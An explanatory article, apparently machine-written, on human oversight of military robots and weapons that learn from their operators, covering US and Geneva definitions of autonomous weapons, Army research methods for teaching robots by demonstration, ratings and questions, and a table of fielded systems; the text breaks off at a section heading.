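# Human oversight of military robots and weapons that learn from their operators

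## What is a military system that learns from its operators, and what does overseeing it involve?

A military system that learns from its operators is a robot or weapon whose behaviour changes in response to what the people working with it do. A soldier may drive it along a route, take the controls when it makes a mistake, rate its choices or answer its questions. Software turns those acts into a rule that the machine later applies by itself. Armies are interested because soldiers can often show a machine what they want but cannot put it into code. Such a machine is harder to oversee than one that stays as its makers built it, because its behaviour may have changed since inspectors tested it.

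Most published experiments with military systems that learn from their operators use unarmed robots that learn to navigate terrain, but most of the rules, and nearly all of the public debate, concern weapons. Navigation robots and weapons should be considered separately, because a robot's success in learning to stay on a road is weak evidence about a machine that helps choose targets, and a rule for weapons may not cover the robot at all.

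### Policies, training and updates

A robot's *policy*, in the engineering sense, is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does. For example, the policy might make the robot steer left at a certain speed when it receives a particular camera image and position. Programmers write this rule by hand for older machines. A learning machine's policy instead contains many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the robot's outputs fit the training examples. An update replaces these numbers with newly trained ones, so the robot may turn where it used to go straight, even though it looks the same from the outside.

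The U.S. Army Research Laboratory tried this on unarmed robots around the end of the 2010s. *Improving Battle Buddy Bots*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a pilot test at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. Researchers drove a robot along short stretches of road, and from those few examples it learned to keep to roads and avoid grass and trees. Ethan Stump, a roboticist at the laboratory, argued for the method because a soldier may want a robot to drive in a particular way but be unable to explain it in equations. His colleague John Rogers described a further step. When a soldier sees a trained robot do something unwanted in the field, the soldier takes control through a remote link and drives it where it should have gone, and the robot learns from the correction. The article gives no success rates for the road-following,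 and Rogers was describing how the system should work in the field rather than reporting trial results.

Rogers's further step moves from offline learning to in-situ learning, also called online learning. Offline learning ends before a system goes into use. Engineers train and test the policy, and soldiers receive a fixed version. In-situ learning continues while the system is in use. A fixed policy can still be unsafe or unpredictable, because it can fail badly in situations missing from its training data, but a tester who finds a fault in it today can expect to find the same fault tomorrow. If a policy keeps learning, its faults may change, so test results can go out of date.

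In-situ learning can also run at different speeds. A robot might adjust its policy mid-mission, minutes after a correction. Or it might only store the corrections, and a technician back at base then trains a new version from them. The policy changes after fielding in both cases, but only the second gives anyone a chance to examine the new version before it acts.

### The sergeant and the 12 robots

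In an invented example, a sergeant spends 20 runs teaching a ground robot that the army has already fielded. The sergeant teaches it to follow covered routes by driving it along ditches and hedges and behind buildings, out of an enemy's view. On the same runs, the sergeant teaches it to flag vehicles for engagement by marking on the screen any vehicle in the camera's view that the sergeant would want attacked. Software trains a new policy from recordings of the runs. The unit then copies the policy to 12 robots that other soldiers will operate.

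During the 20 runs, the sergeant was both the *operator*, the person directing the machine, and the *teacher*, the person whose actions change what it does. After the copying, the soldier in charge of the seventh robot operates a machine that someone else taught, perhaps on different terrain and in a different season.

The 20 runs can teach a robot different kinds of things. One is how to move, such as by following a hedge. A robot that learns this badly gets stuck, gives away its position or hits something. Another is how to recognise things, such as telling a vehicle from a shed or a tank from a tractor. The Army Research Laboratory also worked on recognition, using software from Carnegie Mellon University that labelled every pixel of the camera image as road, vegetation, building and so on. Deciding when to use force is a separate matter. It involves judging whether to attack a particular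 vehicle at a particular moment, given the people standing near it. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies directly to this decision. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions in attack.

The recordings mix these lessons together, even though they are distinct in principle. Suppose the sergeant marks most military trucks but passes over one parked beside a school. The sergeant may have skipped it because of the school, because it was out of range, or because he or she was looking the other way. The recording shows only that the mark is missing, and the training software will fit the policy to that whatever the reason was. The sergeant may believe that the runs taught the robot only what a military truck looks like, when they also taught it something about which trucks to attack. Movement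 gets mixed in as well, because a robot that has learned to stay behind hedges will see most vehicles partly hidden and from low down.

### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by whether the weapon learns. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system should engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *Operator-supervised* autonomous weapon systems are a subset of the autonomous class, designed so that an operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. These definitions may change, since NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President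 Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026.

Academics and journalists more often describe a person as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop of decisions that leads to an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" most closely to the operator-supervised one. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that the loop labels are not universally agreed legal categories.

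| Pentagon class | Loop label | What it would mean for the 12 robots, if armed |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | A robot flags a vehicle, and the operator decides whether to attack it |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | A robot attacks the vehicles it flags unless the operator stops it |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Out of the loop | A robot attacks the vehicles it flags, and no operator is in a position to stop it |

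The same machine could belong in any row of the table. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, and has marketed them with an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage. So a drone that could plausibly count as autonomous reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one, by design and by standing procedure. Autonomy also does not depend on learning from soldiers. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters from the early 1990s, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of autonomous, while the road-following robot at Camp Lejeune learned from people but was not a weapon.

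The sergeant's update can change which vehicles the 12 robots flag without changing how the robots are classified. They are still semi-autonomous because an operator approves each attack. But each operator now chooses from a list shaped by the sergeant's habits, and will probably never see the vehicles that the robot failed to flag.

Under the definitions in the directive's glossary, the sergeant's teaching does not count as an operator's selection of a target. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets such as a model of tank. From 20 runs, a robot learns a class of vehicles, those that look and behave like the marked ones. Unless someone selects the actual vehicle or formation when the weapon is used, the weapon is autonomous.

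It is less clear how closely operators have to select the target. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear under the directive whether the drones may hunt them one at a time. A real attack raised a similar difficulty on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India, citing an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that human operators directed the drone towards the station and that its software then chose the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks. A weapon's class depends on questions like whether directing a drone towards a gas station counts as selecting the target.

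If the 12 robots carry no weapons and only pass their flags to a gun elsewhere, whether they count as part of an autonomous weapon may depend on whose definition applies. The US Directive 3000.09 exempts unarmed platforms. In Geneva, where states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a group of government experts agreed in September 2026 on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any set of weapons and technical parts, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by the person operating it. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that these words, read literally, could include a sensor just because it is capable of contributing to an attack. The group's chair maintained that the phrase means the same as the reference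 in earlier drafts to functionally integrated components. If Sari is right, the Geneva description could cover an unarmed scout whose flags trigger a distant gun, even though the US directive exempts the scout itself as a platform.

### Three standards of human control

None of the three phrases that governments and campaigners use for the human part in all this has an agreed definition.

*Meaningful human control* is the demand that people keep enough influence over, and responsibility for, each use of force. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots holds in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without such control.

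The United States requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This standard does not require constant control. U.S. diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the setting. Their successors sought similar flexibility in Geneva in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

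The Geneva drafts, including *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2026), use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It means as much judgement and control as the circumstances require for the weapon's use to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). Turkey said at the September 2026 session, according to a United Nations transcript, that it reads the references to judgment and control as adding no new legal standard.

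### Six moments of oversight

Whichever standard applies, people have to exercise it at some particular time. For a system that learns from its operators there are six occasions.

1. In design, engineers and procurement officials decide what the system can learn at all. They could, for instance, let the sergeant's runs change the steering and keep the flagging fixed.
2. In teaching, the sergeant chooses where to drive and which vehicles to mark. A superior can decide who may teach, and can throw out a bad run.
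3. In approving an update, someone compares the new policy with the old one and decides whether it goes onto one robot, onto 12 or onto none.
4. In activating the system, a commander judges that this machine, with this version of its policy, suits this mission, and sets the mission parameters: target types, area, duration, number of engagements.
5. During the mission, the operator watches, accepts or refuses flags, and can call a halt. Under Directive 3000.09 a weapon that cannot keep an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or obtain further input from the operator.
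6. In investigation afterwards, investigators work out what happened, which version was running and which lessons went into it.

A weapon with a fixed policy also goes through design, activation, use and, if something goes wrong, investigation. It may receive new software too, and the U.S. Department of Defense requires testing of changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests. But engineers write that software deliberately and can hold it back until it is ready. When operators teach the weapon, new behaviour arises in the unit as a by-product of ordinary work, and can appear whenever someone takes the controls. Teaching therefore becomes a separate stage for oversight, and approval becomes routine instead of rare. The department's directive covers the training of operators at length but has no provision addressed to operators who train the machine. It applies to their teaching indirectly,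 by requiring data sources that the relevant personnel can audit.

The sergeant has partly determined how the robot behaves. The engineers chose the learning method and somebody approved the result, but the robot learned its preference for hedges and its attention to trucks from one soldier, who has never seen the code and could not read the policy. A programmer knows when a line of code is finished and what it is for. In the arrangement that Rogers described, a soldier who takes the controls to deal with an immediate problem also teaches the robot, intentionally or not. Steering the robot around a flooded ditch keeps it dry that afternoon, but may also teach it to avoid the ditches that gave it a covered route.

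States disagree on how many of these moments international rules should cover. A working paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) submitted in August discussed a draft that still required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The report that the Geneva group adopted in September affirms the need for human control and judgment. But it dropped all four terms and the references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The terms could return, because in November the convention's parties gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite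 lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. For the 12 robots, traceability would be the most practical loss. If one of them flags a school bus, an investigator needs a record linking the flag to the version of the policy that produced it, and that version to the sergeant's 20 runs.

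## How can a robot learn a behaviour from a soldier?

The teaching method determines how much of the robot a soldier's lesson can change and whether anyone can check the change afterwards. Depending on the method, one correction with a joystick might alter about 20 numbers with plain meanings, such as the penalty for driving on grass, or thousands of numbers that mean nothing on their own.

Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and its partner universities developed the military versions of most of these methods and published them between 2017 and 2021. They worked with unarmed ground robots, simulated robots and, in one case, a video game. None of their experiments involved teaching a machine to select or attack a target.

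### Copying the driver's commands

In behavioural cloning, the most direct method, the robot learns to issue the commands that its driver issued. While the sergeant in the earlier example steers along a hedge, a recorder stores pairs several times a second: what the sensors registered, and how far the sergeant was pushing the joystick at that moment. At ten pairs a second, a ten-minute run yields 6,000. Training software feeds each stored sensor reading to the policy, compares the policy's command with the sergeant's, and adjusts the policy's numbers to shrink the total difference:

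minimise Σ ‖a − π(x)‖²

Here x is a sensor reading, a is the sergeant's command and π(x) is the policy's command for the same reading. The robot can then steer by itself, but its small errors can compound because they take it into situations missing from the recordings (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026, *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*). The same procedure would work on the sergeant's vehicle marks, with "marked" or "not marked" in place of the joystick position.

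### Inferring terrain costs from a few drives

A robot can also infer a driver's preferences from the route they choose. A sergeant who keeps taking a longer route by road when a shorter one crosses a field presumably prefers road to grass. Engineers call this kind of inference inverse optimal control. Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2019) used it in *Robot navigation from human demonstration* to teach a ground robot to move through a mock village.

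A person drives the robot from a start to a goal in the way that the robot should learn to drive. Along the way a laser scanner finds obstacles, and software labels the ground in the camera images as road, grass and so on. The robot combines all this into a map of small square cells. The method gives every cell a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

In this formula s is a cell. Each φ is a feature of the cell, for example 1 if the cell is road and 0 if it isn't, and each θ is the weight of that feature. The reward of a path is the sum of the rewards of its cells. Training looks for the weights that make the driver's own paths most likely, on the assumption that more rewarding paths are exponentially more likely:

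P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, so the probabilities add up to one. Since less rewarding paths keep some probability, the method can still work when the driver is sometimes careless. The software starts with random weights. For each feature, it compares the amount in the driver's paths with the amount expected under the current weights. It raises the weight if the driver's amount is higher and lowers it if the driver's amount is lower, repeating this until the two roughly agree.

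Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a road route of six cells or by a shortcut across four cells of grass. The weights for road and grass both start at −1, so every cell carries the same penalty and the shortcut scores higher. The sergeant takes the road, crossing six road cells and no grass cells, whereas the weights predicted an average of 0.7 road cells and 3.5 grass cells. If the software moves each weight by a tenth of the difference between the actual and predicted numbers of cells, the road weight rises to −0.47 and the grass weight falls to −1.35.

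| | Road route (6 cells) | Grass shortcut (4 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before the lesson | −6 | −4 |
| Probability before | 12% | 88% |
| Reward after one adjustment | −2.8 | −5.4 |
| Probability after | 93% | 7% |

A few drives may not be enough to determine the weights, even though the weights look easy to interpret. If the sergeant takes the road on nine runs out of ten, a road weight of −1 with a grass weight of −2.05 fits that record, but so does a road weight of 0 with a grass weight of −0.55. In a place where the road route is 20 cells long and the shortcut is still four, the first pair would send the robot over the grass almost every time, while the second would still send it along the road nine times in ten. The robot would need drives from places with different layouts to learn how long a detour the sergeant would accept.

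Road and grass weights alone can't express a preference for driving on the road but close to its edge, so Wigness and colleagues added blurred copies of each map, in which a road cell near grass takes on a little of the grass value. The learned reward then peaked slightly along the side of the road.

The researchers tested this roadside behaviour first. A person trained the robot by driving it six times at a wooded road junction. The researchers later sent it between points in an army-style training village where it had not been trained, and measured the average distance between its path and that of a person driving the same route in the desired way. They compared it with a standard planner that used only the obstacle map. The trained robot stayed closer to the human path at eight of the nine test sites. At one of these, its average distance was 1.7 metres, compared with 2.9 for the standard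 planner. At the ninth site it did worse, with 4.2 metres against 3.2, and left the road on one run. The road there was narrow and had little grass beside it, so the researchers suspect that the robot lacked the cue it had learned to follow.

These numbers are less precise than they look. GPS errors near some buildings reached two or three metres, more than the gap between the two planners at most sites. The researchers had to correct for these errors by realigning each path to a surveyed starting point. The standard planner also had no information about what the driver wanted, so beating it shows that the robot learned some of the roadside behaviour but is weaker evidence that it drives well.

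The second behaviour is the nearest published counterpart to the sergeant's lesson in covered routes. In four drives, a person kept the robot close to buildings and out of open areas. The researchers collected the drives, retrained the robot and tested it within the last few hours of their field trial. At the one site they tested, the robot's path was on average 1.4 metres from the human's, compared with 5.2 metres for the standard planner's. Wigness and colleagues call the behaviour "covert", but its features were obstacles, road, grass and the distances to them. Nothing in the map represented where an observer might stand, so a robot trained this way would follow the side of a wall facing the enemy as readily as the other side.

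A third behaviour took 12 drives to teach. The robot had to follow the road edge but go round circular danger zones, which represented suspected explosives. The researchers marked these zones on the map by hand. The robot's average distances from the human path were only slightly smaller than the standard planner's, and at one site they were nearly equal, at 1.68 and 1.70 metres. Yet on a route where the standard planner drove into a danger zone, the trained robot went round it. A few metres inside a blast radius barely change an average taken over the whole route. A safety test of this behaviour would have to count entries into the zones, which the published results do not report.

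#### Correcting the robot in the field

Wigness and colleagues also built an online version for the kind of field correction that Rogers described in the AFCEA article. When a teammate takes over with a game controller to show the right route, the robot records the drive with its current map and adds it to all the earlier demonstrations. It then retrains for at most 30 seconds, starting from the weights it was already using, and continues with the new weights.

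A soldier holds the controller's left trigger to take control of the robot, for instance to stop it hitting something, and holds both triggers to take control and record a lesson. The soldier can therefore steer round a flooded ditch without teaching the robot to avoid ditches, but must remember which trigger does what, because the two actions are easy to confuse.

In the published demonstration, the robot began with random weights. After three lessons in following the road edge, it planned a route through the grass, which a fourth lesson corrected. The researchers then put danger zones on the map, and the robot planned a route straight through one because no lesson had involved them. Two more drives taught it to go around. The researchers reported a single scenario, with pictures of the planned routes but no error measurements, so the demonstration shows that quick correction is possible,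 but not how often it works.

### Tuning a planner that already works

Many robots have a planner, a program written by engineers that chooses speeds and turns to reach a goal without hitting anything. Planners have settings, and an expert may need days to adjust them for a new place. *APPLD* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), short for adaptive planner parameter learning from demonstration, keeps the planner and learns its settings from a person driving the robot.

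The driver was one of the researchers, who had played video games but did not know the planner's inner workings. The driver used an Xbox controller to steer a small wheeled robot through a maze in 52 seconds while software recorded the laser readings and the commands. A statistical program then divided the drive wherever the pattern of readings and commands changed. This produced four segments, or contexts, which matched the four parts of the maze: curved walls, scattered obstacles, a narrow corridor and open space.

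For each context k, the software searched for the settings under which the planner would have issued commands closest to the driver's:

θₖ = the θ that minimises Σ ‖a − G_θ(x)‖²

The sum runs over the recorded moments in that context. As before, x is what the robot sensed and a is what the driver commanded, while G_θ(x) is the command the planner gives with settings θ. This is also behavioural cloning, but training can adjust only eight settings per context. The search took about eight hours on a laptop. The software also trained a small neural network to recognise the four contexts from the laser readings. As it drives, the robot takes the network's most common classification over the last few readings and loads the settings for that context.

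| Part of the maze | Learned top speed (default 0.50 m/s) | Learned safety margin (default 0.30 m) | Driver's time | Time with default settings | Time with learned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved walls | 0.80 m/s | 0.19 m | 12.1 s | 30.2 s | 9.4 s |
| Obstacles | 0.71 m/s | 0.39 m | 9.0 s | 12.3 s | 7.7 s |
| Narrow corridor | 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 24.1 s | 49.5 s | 19.1 s |
| Open space | 1.59 m/s | 0.42 m | 7.3 s | 15.1 s | 7.2 s |

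The robot's times are averages of ten runs, counting each failed run as 60 seconds. With the default settings, the robot failed eight of its ten runs through the corridor. With the learned settings, it never failed, and it crossed the whole maze in 43 seconds, nine seconds faster than its teacher. When Xiao and colleagues learned one group of settings from the whole drive, instead of one for each context, the robot failed 29 of 30 runs outside the open space.

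The robot could beat the driver it learned from because the driver sometimes overshot or stopped and started again, and a well-tuned planner smooths out such mistakes. But the robot drove in the same maze where it had learned, and the only goal was to get through quickly. In a second test, a different robot with a different planner learned from a 17-second drive in an office hallway. The learned settings matched the drive more closely than settings that a group of roboticists had spent several days tuning. This comparison favours APPLD because it scores similarity to that drive, which is what the software had optimised.

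Xiao and colleagues argue that their method preserves the safety of the existing planner, but one of the eight settings it can change is the safety margin around obstacles. Near the curved walls, the lesson cut that margin from 30 centimetres to 19. The planner still steered to avoid collisions, but with less room for error. How much protection it gives depends on which settings the engineers allow teaching to change.

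The Army saw this as a way for many more soldiers to teach robots. In the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020), Garrett Warnell, one of the researchers, said that soldiers at existing training sites could improve autonomous systems "simply by operating their vehicles as normal". Tests with soldiers driving were still only planned. In the published method, the robot learns groups of settings offline and then only switches between them as it moves from place to place, although the laboratory described it as re-tuning itself in real time.

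The same group then reduced what the teacher had to do. *APPL* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes APPLI, in which a person watches the robot and takes over only where it fails or drives poorly. After four interventions, the robot's average time fell from 134 seconds to 71 on the training course, and from 109 to 59 on a similar course it had not seen. It learned less from a full demonstration, apparently because the teacher drove too cautiously in places where the planner was already doing well. When APPLI's software has low confidence that it recognises a context, it returns to the default settings. In APPLE, another version, the person only rates the driving as good or bad, and the software picks the settings it predicts will be rated best. In *APPLR*, Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) removed the teacher and let the robot practise in simulation, which in their tests worked better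 than learning settings from a demonstration.

### Predicting a person's ratings

Demonstration requires somebody who can do the task, or at least control the robot while it does it, whereas rating only requires somebody who can recognise good work. *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, an Army article (Conant, 2018), compares the rater to a basketball fan who can judge a three-point shot without being able to make one.

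*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns to predict its trainer's ratings. The trainer watches the machine act and occasionally presses a button to signal approval or disapproval. The software records what was on the screen, what the machine did and when the rating came. It uses these records to train a neural network, Ĥ(s, a), which estimates the rating the trainer would give action a in situation s. The machine then always takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

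The main difficulty is working out which action a rating refers to, because people take time to react. If a trainer presses "bad" two seconds after a robot turns left, the robot may have done several other things in between. Warnell and colleagues assumed that a rating concerns something the machine did between roughly 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, and trained the network to minimise

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

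where h is the actual rating and w is the probability that the trainer meant this particular action. The probability is zero for anything that happened after the rating, or too long before it. The network updates as soon as a rating arrives. It also keeps retraining on stored ratings, about once every half second, so one press of the button counts many times.

Warnell and colleagues tested the system on the Atari bowling game. The player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball and can make it curve once. Before involving any participants, the researchers trained part of the network to compress screen images from random play into 100 numbers. Nine people then each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and trained a fresh machine for 15 minutes. A session typically produced about 1,000 ratings.

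After seven minutes of training, the machines' average score passed the nine trainers' own average at the game. After 15 minutes it passed the published average of a professional games tester. Six of the nine machines ended up beating their trainers, and the other three roughly matched theirs. An older version of the method, which used a simpler formula in place of the neural network and was taught by nine other trainers, learned nothing useful in the same time, and nor did two standard programs that learn from the game's own score.

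The result shows that a machine can become more skilled than its teacher. But bowling is easy to rate, because the machine had four possible actions and the trainers could see within seconds how many pins had fallen. They tended to wait for the pins before rating, and assuming that delays of two to four seconds were less likely gave worse results. A soldier who rates a robot's choice of route may have to wait an hour to find out whether it was a good one, and may never find out if no enemy was watching, so the rating would be based on how the route looked.

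A person also can't read the resulting preferences out of the network. The part that learned from ratings contains roughly 2,000 numbers, judging by its published dimensions, and none has a meaning of its own. A person can show the network a particular screen and see which rating it predicts for each action, but that tests only one situation at a time.

### Choosing between two behaviours

People find it hard to give consistent scores. A route that earns seven out of ten in the morning may earn five in the afternoon, after the soldier has seen better ones. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe an alternative in which the robot shows two behaviours and the person picks the better one. This is preference learning. The software looks for a reward formula under which the person's choices are likely,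 commonly by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This has the same form as the path probabilities in the road and grass example. With that example's weights after one adjustment, the software would calculate a 93% probability that the sergeant chooses the road. If the sergeant chose the grass, the weights would have to change a lot.

The soldier can also learn from the robot's questions. If the robot offers two routes that both follow the hedge and then split at a gate, the soldier can guess that it has learned about hedges and is unsure about gates. Habibian and colleagues cite systems that choose their questions partly to show the soldier what the robot has learned and what it is still unsure about.

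In *Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks*, Hayes and Marge (2020), at the Army Research Laboratory, proposed to collect preferences from ordinary speech. One soldier who sends a robot to photograph a room may want a single wide picture quickly, while another may want several angles. A correction such as "No, robot do X" would count against what the robot had just done, and moving on to the next task with an explicit "yes" would count in favour of it. The robot would gradually learn where each user likes it to stop and which way it should face.

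Hayes and Marge described work in progress and reported no results. They also identified a problem that more natural speech would create. If a soldier says "Go to the room in front of you" and then "Turn to face the crate", the second order might mean that the robot stopped facing the wrong way, or it might be the next step of a plan that is going well. The robot would learn opposite lessons from the two readings.

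### Asking the soldier

In the methods so far, the software infers what the teacher wants from what the teacher does, but a robot can also ask. In *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a robot receives an order about an object it doesn't know, such as "Pick up the temporal emitter".

The researchers first watched 22 people each control a virtual robot on a spacecraft and try to put six tools in the right containers. The tools had invented names, and 12 similar ones served as distractors. Participants could send text messages to a commander, played by an experimenter who gave scripted orders and standardised answers. They needed only 1.72 questions on average to clear up an ambiguity. Half of their messages were open questions, such as what colour a tool was or where it lay, and 15 per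 cent were yes-or-no questions. They asked about colour more than any other property, even though only half the kinds of tool varied in colour. A companion paper, *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (2021), sorted the questions into types and used them to draw up guidelines for robots.

Gervits and colleagues then wrote a program that chooses its own questions. It lists the objects that the order could refer to and works out how much each question would narrow them down. For an open question about a property, the value of asking is the entropy of the possible answers:

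U = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where P(v) is the probability of answer v. Entropy is high when many answers are about equally likely. Suppose eight tools come in four colours, two of each, and in two sizes. With logarithms to base two, asking the colour is worth 2 units, asking the size is worth 1, and asking "Is it red?" is worth 0.81. The program asks the colour, hears "red" and has two tools left. If they differ in size, one more question settles it. The program also works out beforehand the smallest group of properties that tells all the objects apart, and doesn't ask about anything else.

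In a simulation of the spacecraft, the program needed 1.75 questions per order, about as many as the human participants did. A simpler program that asked at random about properties it didn't yet know needed 2.75. The gap was wider in randomly generated worlds where objects differed in only three ways. There, the first program needed 1.80 questions and the simpler one needed 5.09.

Both programs always found the right object, but the test guaranteed this because another program with perfect knowledge of the scene answered their questions. If a tired soldier called an orange tool "red", the robot would rule out the correct tool, and the study doesn't show what would happen next. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army research enables robots to learn new concepts* (2021) reports another demonstration, in which a virtual robot learned the names of objects, places and goals by asking. The system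 had not yet run on a physical robot. Gervits said in the same article that open-ended questions such as "What does the object look like?" remained a problem, because the robot struggles to interpret the many possible replies.

Dialogue leaves the clearest record of any of these methods because the robot stores what it learns as facts that a person can read and correct, for example that "temporal emitter" means the tall red object on the second shelf. The laboratory calls the approach "inherently explainable" because each question follows from a list of what the robot does and does not know. This applies to the facts and the questions, but the approach would not make a camera system's judgement that something is red any easier to inspect.

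### Teaching robots since the Army experiments

These Army experiments predate the spread of *vision-language-action models*, which many robotics laboratories and companies now use. Such a model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots. This second stage is mostly behavioural cloning on a larger scale.

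The robot would appeal to a soldier because it starts out with some grasp of everyday words and objects. It might go to "the blue barrel behind the truck" without being taught what a barrel is, where the program by Gervits and colleagues would have had to ask. Teaching it a new task still requires operating it through the task several times and retraining the model. These models are hard to oversee because they can contain billions of adjustable numbers. A lesson in driving along hedges may change how the robot responds to quite different instructions, and nobody can tell whether it has by reading the numbers. With APPLD, by contrast, an engineer can list the eight settings that a lesson changed for corridors, including a top speed cut by half, and can be sure that the rest of the planner stayed the same.

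Researchers have also studied what teachers believe about the robots they teach. Dallas and colleagues, who study civilian robots, sorted 20 published experiments by how closely teaching and learning were linked. A robot might not learn from the session at all, or it might update once after the session, at several points during it, or continuously. On this scale, behavioural cloning and APPLD update once, the online version of inverse optimal control updates after each correction, and Deep TAMER updates more or less continuously.

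Some of the 20 experiments used robots that followed a script and learned nothing. Their teachers still exaggerated their own movements and changed their timing, because the robots looked and reacted as if they were learning. When a robot updated only once, after the session, teachers could not see what it had learned and tended to give less varied lessons. Dallas and colleagues present this as a preliminary analysis of papers from a single reference list, and none of the experiments involved soldiers. But it would be easy for soldiers to think a robot was learning when it was not. A sergeant who corrects a robot on Monday and sees it take the right path on Tuesday may conclude that it has learned, even though the technician has not yet retrained it and the path was easier that day.

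For each method, the table shows how far a lesson can reach and how much of it an inspector could read afterwards without testing the robot.

| Method | What the soldier does | What a lesson can change | Can a person read what was learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Drives, or marks objects | Any command or mark that the policy produces | Hardly, if the policy is a neural network |
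| Inverse optimal control | Drives a few routes, or corrects one | The costs of terrain and obstacles, and so the choice of route | Mostly: about 20 weights and a map of rewards, although other weights may fit the same drives |
| APPLD and APPLI | Drives once, or takes over at trouble spots | The planner's settings in each context, including speed and safety margin | Yes for the settings, but not for the network that recognises contexts |
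| Deep TAMER | Rates actions as they happen | The choice among a fixed list of actions | No, although the network can display its predicted ratings for one situation at a time |
| Preference learning | Picks the better of two behaviours, or corrects by voice | The ranking of possible routes or stopping places | Only if the reward formula is simple |
| Dialogue | Answers questions | Stored facts about names, objects, places and goals | Yes |
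| Vision-language-action model with further training | Operates the robot through a task | Potentially anything that the model does | No |

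## Which military systems learn from their operators today?

Armed forces already retrain some of their systems on recordings from real operations. Soldiers seldom correct a robot on the spot, as they do in the Army's experiments. More often, they record a mission, engineers elsewhere use the recordings to train a new version of the software, and technicians load it onto many machines. Public accounts of the systems below do not show any fielded weapon changing its own targeting behaviour during a mission, but one could exist, because armed forces seldom publish how a weapon's software changes. The closest case in those accounts is a 2023 trial with surveillance drones.

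A drone that turns to follow a truck is reacting rather than learning, because its policy stays the same. The main cases fall into three groups, based on when the policy changes, if at all.

| Case | Group | What it learned | From whom | Who approved the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS surveillance drones, 2023 | Changed in use | To recognise known and new targets | Not stated | Not stated | Government announcements of a trial |
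| U.S. Navy mine-hunting drones, since 2022 | Retrained between missions | To tell mines from other objects | Data from missions | Not stated | Navy contracts, but speed claims from the maker |
| Ukrainian drones and video analysis, 2026 | Retrained between missions | To recognise tanks, infantry, drones and other targets | Soldiers' footage, labelled by people not named | The ministry licenses companies, but nobody is named as approving models | Ministry statements |
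| X-62A test aircraft, 2022–23 | Retrained between missions | To fly and dogfight | Simulation and flight data | The test team, with no named approver | Official accounts and on-site reporting |
| Cameras on five U.S. destroyers, 2026 | Retrained between missions (planned) | To recognise vessels | Clips from the ships | Not stated | A contract announced by the maker |
| Russian V2U drone, 2025 | Apparently fixed | Reportedly, to select targets | Unknown | Unknown | Ukrainian intelligence |
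| Turkish Kargu-2 drone, 2020 | Apparently fixed | To classify objects, including people | Unknown | Unknown | A disputed UN report |

These cases support no conclusion about China, current Israeli weapons, or the newest armed ground robots and uncrewed combat aircraft.

### From a recording to a fleet update

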